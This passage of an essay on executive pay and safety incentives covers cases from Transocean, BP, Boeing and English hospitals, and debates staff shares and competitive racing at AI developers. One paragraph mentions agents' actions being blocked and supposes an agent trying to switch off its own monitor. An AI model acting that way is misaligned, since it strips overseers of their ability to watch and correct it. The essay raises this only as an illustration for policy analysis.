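The formula could pay out after such a disaster because deaths had little effect on the rates it used. At a drilling company whose staff work 40 million hours a year, or 200 lots of 200,000 hours, nine deaths would add 9 ÷ 200, or 0.045, to the injury rate. The company could offset this by preventing nine injuries that needed a few stitches. If each death scored 30 separately, the nine would add 1.35 to the severity rate, also a small amount against a target of 38. And because the scale stopped at 30, an incident that could have killed a whole crew scored no more than one that could have killed a single worker.

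The board's compensation committee overrode the formula because of the deaths and cancelled the half based on the injury rate, as Steven Newman, the chief executive, had recommended. It left the other half alone, even though the company had designed that half to capture serious accidents. The financial measures paid nothing that year, and most of what remained of the bonus came from successfully introducing new company software. According to Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011), five top executives received $898,282 between them. After a public outcry, they gave the safety part to a fund for the victims' families.

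Newman's salary and target bonus were each $900,000, and his long-term awards had a target value of $5.4 million. On those figures, the safety part of his bonus was worth $225,000 at target, about 3% of his total target pay. The committee's decision cost him roughly $107,000.

Transocean's directors had been tougher before. They cancelled the safety part of the bonus for 2008 because of deaths, and for 2009 they withheld the executives' entire bonus after four workers died. They wanted to give executives a stronger reason to prevent fatal accidents. The Deepwater Horizon exploded the following year. One accident can't show that the penalty was useless, since it may have prevented others. But the disaster began with a failure to control pressure in the well and a misread test, and a company can reduce sprains and dropped tools without getting better at controlling wells or interpreting tests.

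### BP and Boeing after their accidents

BP, which had hired the Deepwater Horizon, had already been warned about relying on injury rates. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe. The panel distinguished personal safety (preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents) from process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions).

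After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, told staff that safety would be the only basis for bonuses in the last quarter of 2010. BP later based executives' annual bonuses partly on injuries, leaks and other process-safety accidents. BP's most serious process-safety accidents, as the oil industry defines them, fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. But BP counted the accidents itself, and it had fewer sites where they could happen because it sold many of its operations in those years, including the Texas City refinery. It had also reorganised its safety department and faced prosecutors and regulators, so although the bonuses may have helped, nobody can say how much.

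BP's shareholders objected when such a bonus paid out in a bad year for profits. For 2015 Dudley received about $20 million, an increase of roughly a fifth, because BP had beaten its targets for safety and operations. That year BP also made its largest annual loss up to then, mostly because of a charge of about $12 billion for the 2010 oil spill. 59% of shareholders rejected the pay award in an advisory vote. A safety bonus is supposed to pay out in such a year if the company really was safer, but a board that wants one should expect to have to defend it.

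Boeing changed its bonuses after a panel blew out of one of its 737 MAX aircraft in flight in January 2024 because workers had not refitted four bolts. In the commercial aircraft business, financial results had decided 75% of the annual bonus and operational measures the other 25%. Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60%, and required staff to complete safety training before they could receive any bonus. The change came years after two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Even after those crashes, Boeing does not appear among the companies that Bebchuk and Tallarita list as using ESG goals (which they define to include customers' interests) in the chief executive's 2020 pay.

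The weight is large enough to matter to a factory manager, but its effect is hard to isolate. After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines and aircraft makers, limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, and it did not raise the limit until October 2025. Its inspectors were in the factories for much of that time. Because the regulator kept Boeing from building faster, managers had less to gain from hurrying, however their bonuses were calculated. An AI company that adopted the same bonus would have no such limit on how fast it could release models.

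### English hospital targets

The clearest improvement came from a scheme that relied more on the threat of dismissal than on pay. From 2001 the British government rated each hospital trust in England (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) from zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, most of them for waiting times. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the approach as "targets and terror". Twelve hospital trusts received no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

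The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the middle of 2004. Long waits for operations fell too, and faster than in Scotland and Wales, which had the same kind of health service but no star ratings. That comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after one, although the government was also spending much more on English hospitals.

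From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only about 40%. Within a year of the target counting towards their star ratings, even the worst service managed close to 70%. The target had hardly changed, so the improvement seems to have come from the consequences of missing it.

Some of the improvement was false, because managers could hit these targets without treating anyone sooner. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some of these services recorded a suspiciously large number of calls at just under eight minutes. Services could also decide which calls to classify as life-threatening. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of entering.

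The worst known harm occurred at Bristol Eye Hospital, where managers met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the targets did not cover. At least 25 people lost some of their sight as a result. This is very close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when an employer rewards only one of two competing tasks.

Bevan and Hood thought the government should have systematically audited the figures, which hospitals and ambulance services mostly recorded themselves. They also suggested making inspections less predictable, so that managers could not concentrate on a few known numbers. Some AI testers keep their tests secret from developers for the same reason.

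The targets helped patients despite the cheating. Those who would have waited a year and a half for a new hip got one sooner.

### When this kind of pay worked

| Scheme | What it measured | Who measured it | What managers could lose | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESG goals at large US companies | Mostly broad social and environmental aims | The company and its board | About 2.5% of a chief executive's yearly pay | Executives nearly always met the goals, with no clear rise in ratings |
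| Carbon goals in 21 countries | Emissions | Mostly the companies | Very little | Emissions fell, though the evidence is weak |
| Transocean, 2010 | Injuries and potential severity | Rig managers, with company review | About 3% of the chief executive's target pay | Good scores in the year of a disaster |
| BP after 2010 | Leaks, fires and injuries | The company, using industry definitions | The whole bonus for one quarter, part of it later | Serious accidents fell as BP sold operations |
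| Boeing after 2024 | Safety and quality in production | The company, with a regulator also inspecting | 60% of the bonus in commercial aircraft | Hard to separate from the regulator's limit |
| English hospitals | Waiting times | Mostly the hospitals | The chief executive's job | Waits fell, with some cheating and neglect |

These cases suggest that such schemes work best when the events they measure are frequent, someone outside the organisation defines and checks the measure, and managers have a lot to lose. Six cases are too few to prove this, and the emissions result fits the last condition badly because little money was involved. Cutting emissions often saves fuel or avoids a fine, so a small bonus may be enough when the company already has other reasons to act. Managers would usually need a stronger incentive to delay a profitable AI model.

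Even when a scheme meets all these conditions, managers may improve the measure without improving safety. Transocean's injury rate covered frequent events and followed an industry standard, yet it was low in the year of the explosion. A board also has to choose events with the same causes as the disaster it wants to prevent. BP did this when it began to pay managers for preventing leaks, since a leak that doesn't ignite may have the same cause as one that destroys a refinery.

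An AI developer has plenty of small failures to count, such as the thousands of actions by its agents that Anthropic blocked in August. Some are probably minor, such as an agent trying to open a file it doesn't need. Others are more like a gas leak on an oil rig. An agent that tries and fails to switch off its own monitor has done little harm, but the same behaviour in a more capable model could be disastrous. A board that wanted to learn from BP would pay most attention to this second type. It would still be guessing how these failures relate to disasters, because AI developers have had nothing comparable to the decades of explosions that oil companies can study.

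AI developers only partly meet the condition of outside measurement. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, and a few outside evaluators now work inside the companies. But no regulator has defined a near miss in AI as precisely as OSHA defines a recordable injury, and each developer monitors itself for incidents. A third of English ambulance services altered their response times, even though these are far simpler to measure than AI safety incidents.

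A board could give safety enough weight in a hired manager's pay, as Boeing did for its commercial aircraft staff, but could not easily do so for a founder with billions of dollars in shares. The hospital scheme avoided that problem because it put managers' jobs at risk, and none of the managers owned their hospital. A minister could also replace a hospital's chief executive without worrying that the doctors and nurses would follow the executive to a competitor.

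## Whether leaders' motives and rivals' pressure matter more than pay

Many people who run hospitals chose the work because they wanted to help patients, and a bonus may do little to motivate them. Some leaders of AI companies may be just as committed to their mission. Others may want to be careful but believe that their investors, staff and rivals won't let them. In either case, even an excellent pay contract could change very little.

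### Leaders who already want the mission to succeed

"Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents" (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models committed employees. In the model, an organisation hires an employee for a project that may succeed or fail, and her effort makes success more likely. She wants money, but she also values success for its own sake, more so when the organisation's mission is close to her own idea of a good one. The organisation can pay her a bonus for success but cannot fine her for failure.

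Suppose success is worth $8 million to the board, and every $1 million it is worth to the leader makes her work hard enough to raise the chance of success by ten percentage points. The best bonus is then half the difference between what success is worth to the board and what it is worth to her without a bonus.

| Value of success to the leader, without a bonus | Best bonus | Chance of success | Board's expected gain after the bonus |
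|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 million | 40% | $1.6 million |
| $2 million | $3 million | 50% | $2.5 million |
| $4 million | $2 million | 60% | $3.6 million |
| $8 million | $0 | 80% | $6.4 million |

A leader who shares the mission works harder for a smaller bonus, so the board gains more by finding the right person than by perfecting her contract. But it can do without a bonus entirely only if she values success as much as the board does and means the same thing by it. Someone who longs to be the first to build AGI is highly motivated, but she might resist when the board asks her to wait.

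Besley and Ghatak also point out that people who joined for one mission may resist a change to it. They were thinking of public services that are slow to innovate. At an AI company with a safety mission, that resistance could be useful.

### When money replaces motivation

In Besley and Ghatak's model, a bonus adds to the motivation a leader already has. Other researchers think it can also reduce that motivation, an effect they call crowding out. A board that offers its chief executive money for reporting dangers honestly may make her think that it expected her to lie, or that honesty is optional.

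With the numbers above, a leader who values success at $4 million has a 40% chance of achieving it without a bonus. If a $1 million bonus halved her own motivation, the chance would fall to 30%. A $2 million bonus would bring it back to 40%, so the board would have spent the money without improving the chance of success.

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres then began fining parents 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for being more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents kept arriving late.

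Parents may have stopped feeling guilty about keeping a teacher waiting once the fine let them buy her time cheaply. Or they may have learned that a small fine was the worst that could happen to them. Either explanation is a reason to be wary of small penalties. A large AI developer might see California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation of SB 53 much as those parents saw the 10-shekel fine.

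The same researchers also sent pairs of Israeli school pupils from door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, while those offered 1% of what they raised collected 154 and those offered 10% collected 219. The researchers paid the commissions, so the charities lost nothing. If leaders respond similarly, a token safety bonus could be worse than either a large one or none. For comparison, Microsoft tied 1.25% of Satya Nadella's target pay to security.

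### Who applies for the job

Pay can also change who wants a job, and experiments on this have produced conflicting results. When Zambia created a new post for community health workers, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues (2020) varied the recruitment posters across 48 districts, with some stressing career prospects and others service to the community. The career posters attracted some less public-spirited applicants, but the most able applicants they attracted cared as much about the community as those elsewhere, and it was these applicants who got the jobs. All the recruits worked on the same terms. Those who had answered the career posters made 29% more home visits, and about 25% fewer children in their areas were underweight.

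Erika Deserranno (2019) found something closer to the opposite in Uganda, where the development organisation BRAC was recruiting village health promoters. She varied what people heard about the likely earnings. A higher figure attracted more applicants, but it made people think the job did less for the community and put off some of the most public-spirited people. This hurt BRAC, because public-spirited promoters stayed longer and performed better.

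Careful selection may explain part of the difference, since an employer that can spot able and committed people has less to fear if it also attracts greedy ones. The jobs and the advertisements also differed. A poster about a career in public health gives a somewhat different impression from a promise of higher earnings.

None of these experiments involved a chief executive. Their subjects included parents charged a $3 fine and health workers in rural Uganda, so the results may not apply to a founder with $20 billion, and nobody is going to run an experiment that assigns founders' pay at random. Crowding out also seems most likely when people have been doing something for nothing. AI companies already pay most of their leaders enormous sums in shares, so if money can drive out motivation, those shares are a much more likely cause than a safety bonus would be.

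### Whether recruits come for the mission

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Dario Amodei has begun to question whether newer employees are joining his company, Anthropic, for the right reasons. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

It is a good question, but the right answer is fairly obvious. Some applicants spend thousands of dollars on interview coaching, and a coach could quickly teach them how to answer this one. An anonymous writer on a workplace website reported answering no and thought the interviewer disliked it. So the question may screen out some candid applicants as well as greedy ones.

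Turning down money is more convincing evidence of motive. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports Amodei's claim that many of his staff had rejected offers from Meta, although Anthropic would not match them, and that Anthropic kept its staff better than Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. Commitment to the mission probably explains part of that, but those employees also owned Anthropic shares. Shares worth $3 million at the June 2025 option price would have been worth more than $100 million at the November 2026 offer price. Nobody could have been sure of that gain in 2025, but an employee's decision to stay still doesn't show whether they stayed out of principle or for the shares.

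Amodei also tries to use recruits' motives to change other companies. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, them down, describes his practice of asking people who join because of one of Anthropic's safety policies to tell the companies they rejected. He says those companies soon take an interest in the policy. If he is right, employees' motives can make competition safer, which no bonus for his own executives would do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but suspects that some candidates mention a safety policy because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

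### Staff and suppliers with shares

Even a well-intentioned leader needs people to build the models and computers to train them on. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. They limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave large financial stakes to employees and technology suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Shareholders who dislike a decision can vote against it or sell their shares, whereas researchers can take their knowledge elsewhere and suppliers can cut off the computing power.

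Employees in most industries have a reason to oppose risky strategies, because they may lose their jobs if one fails. AI researchers have little fear of this because they can find another job quickly. On this account, staff who own shares stand to gain from a bold release and will push their leaders to make money, even if the leaders would rather be cautious.

The amounts are large enough to make this plausible. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in total. The average per employee was 34 times that at 18 other large technology companies before they listed, after adjusting for inflation. Altman has almost no shares in OpenAI, but he has to keep the loyalty of thousands of people who do. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave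 over his dismissal in 2023, when the staff was much smaller.

At Anthropic the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price, according to Fore, so a 10% fall in the shares would have cost that employee about $4 million. The average overstates a typical engineer's stake, because an estimated 598 employees, not counting the founders, had more than $100 million each. Still, a chief executive who wanted to cancel a major release would be asking her colleagues to risk a lot of money, even if her own contract paid her to cancel it.

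*Amoral Drift* considers staff share awards that would deliver more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. As with a safety bonus for the chief executive, an independent body would have to measure safety, and harm might appear long after the staff had collected their shares.

The chapter also suggests raising money from investors who care about the mission and paying staff more in cash. A company could sell bonds repayable only if it misses its social goals, or low-interest debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission. Employees who pushed for profit at the mission's expense would then reduce the value of their own holdings. According to the chapter, a private start-up probably could not find enough buyers. Anthropic could now offer such bonds to the public, but it would need an enormous number of idealistic investors to replace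 even a small part of its share-based pay.

### Highly paid staff who want more caution

Share ownership has not made every employee a supporter of faster growth. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares there had vested. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of developing ever more capable AI irresponsibly. Fortune (2026) reports that two people still at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, publicly confirmed some of what he said. They criticised the company about two months before it sold shares to the public, when doing so was probably not in their financial interest.

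Something similar has happened on a larger scale at OpenAI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its policy positions follow from how fast its technology is advancing. Some of the researchers are among the best-paid scientists in the world, and an OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep them.

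This is a difficulty for the theory of amoral drift, which correctly predicts that scarce employees will have power over their leaders, but not how they will use it. A researcher who already has $50 million may care less about the next $10 million than about whether her work kills people. But supporting a bill in Illinois is a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than cancelling a model would be, and nobody has yet seen these researchers demand anything that would halve the value of everyone's shares. Dissent also has limits. In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

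Jacobs reports that OpenAI ended a rule that made new employees wait six months before any of their shares vested. The change was probably meant to attract recruits, but it also makes leaving on principle a little less expensive, because new employees may already have some shares when they resign. A board that wanted to hear from people like Coxon could let staff who leave over safety keep more of their shares.

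### Whether only profit-seekers can stay at the frontier

A harsher argument holds that leaders' and employees' motives hardly matter in the long run. Frontier models cost far more than donors will give, so developers need money from investors and computing power from large technology companies, which have their own shareholders. If one developer kept turning down profits for the public's sake, its backers would invest in a less scrupulous one instead. The careful company would fall behind, and eventually only companies that behaved as if they cared solely about profit would remain at the frontier. On this view, a board would achieve nothing by changing its leader's pay.

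Leaders feel this pressure. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei described Anthropic as balancing its mission against survival, days after the company had raised $30 billion.

But the same fundraising is evidence against the strict version of the argument. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in that round, although they knew that trustees without shares could elect most of its board. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March while a nonprofit controlled it. Perhaps the investors assumed that neither mission would cost them much, but they did not insist on a company without one.

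Another problem with the argument is that a company can still be cautious even if it cannot be much more cautious than its rivals. A developer six months ahead can spend three months on extra tests and still be in front. One that is level with its rivals has less room for delay, but two weeks is unlikely to bankrupt it. Competition limits how cautious a company can be, but its leaders still decide how cautious to be within that limit, and their motives and pay can affect that decision.

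### Choices that leaders made alone

In September 2026 Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. He said it would be an "ill-advised moment" given what was happening with safety, and that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). His decision to postpone what could have been a trillion-dollar listing suggests that he had some freedom of action.

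The postponement may not have been much of a sacrifice, though. Ma notes that in June OpenAI was reportedly leaning towards a delay, largely because of SpaceX's listing. SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled, and war and high oil prices had unsettled markets. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) adds that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, and that the $122 billion it had raised gave it flexibility. Altman may well have meant what he said about safety, but a leader who cared only about the share price could have made the same decision.

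Anthropic's refusals seem to have cost it more. It lost government contracts because it would not let the US military use its models without restrictions. It also delayed the general release of its Mythos model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Axios doubts that these choices reduced revenue overall, since the Claude app topped the US app-store charts after the dispute with the military. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances occasionally leave it no choice.

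Amodei could not have known about the app-store charts when he turned the military down. To judge a leader by a decision, outsiders need to know what the leader expected to lose by it, but they can usually see only what the leader actually lost.

### What leaders say they cannot do alone

The clearest statement of the limits is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026 and that now has 1,171 signatures. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, such as ways to check that everyone has done so. They included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki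 of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Altman said AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to adjust. In September he went further, telling Fortune that a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable.

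Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) distinguishes steps a company can take alone from those that need wider agreement. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei thinks common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress need agreement across the industry, and that a further step needs agreement between governments, including authoritarian ones. He warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well.

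These calls are good evidence that many leaders and staff would like to go slower, but weaker evidence that only competition stops them. A leader who asks for a rule that binds everyone gives up nothing until somebody makes the rule, and a leading company might welcome a slowdown that kept every company in its present position. Inviting evaluators in is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

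In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than others. He is also unsure whether being paid billions changes the answer. But he is sure that leaders who take this on must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that they say force them to race. For example, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at a rival, said in a comment on the July letter that he wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

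Amodei has answered part of this challenge by proposing legislation, including speed limits on AI that builds better AI. He still thinks that stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but critics can reasonably ask what evidence would persuade it.

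### Telling a motive problem from a competition problem

A leader may say that rivals force her to hurry. While everybody is racing, it is very hard to tell whether she is right or has found a respectable excuse for doing what makes her rich.

Imagine a leader with no shares who wants only to prevent a catastrophe and thinks her company is more careful than its main rival. The table shows how likely she thinks a catastrophe is in each case.

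| | The rival slows down | The rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| She slows down | 2% | 10% |
| She keeps racing | 4% | 8% |

If the rival slows down, she will slow down as well, because 2% is better than 4%. If it keeps racing, she will too, because she thinks it would be worse to let the more careless company get there first. Her problem really is competition, which no pay contract would solve.

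If a large shareholding led her to underestimate the danger of racing by three percentage points, perhaps without her noticing, the figures in the bottom row would fall to 1% and 5%. Racing would then look safer to her whatever the rival did. The shares would change her behaviour only if the rival slowed down, because she would race against a racing rival even without them.

The best evidence of leaders' motives would therefore be what they do after their rivals have slowed down and outsiders have confirmed it. Leaders who were hurrying because of competition should be relieved to slow down too, while any who look for loopholes or start worrying about a new rival probably had other reasons to hurry. For the test to be fair, the agreement would have to include the competitors they fear, which for American companies means Chinese developers as well as each other.

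No such agreement exists yet, so boards have to rely on weaker signs. They can watch what a leader does when her company is far enough ahead that she could wait. They can also check whether she takes precautions that hardly slow the company, such as publishing the evidence behind its safety claims. If she neglects those, she cannot blame her rivals. These signs don't separate greed from a wish to be first, because both would keep her racing. A board could tell the two apart only by seeing whether she changed course after permanently giving up her shares.

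In the example, taking away the leader's shares makes no difference while the rival races, but it changes her decision once the rival slows down. A board that hopes for an agreement between developers therefore has a reason to reform its leader's pay before the developers sign it, because afterwards her shares could tempt her to break it.
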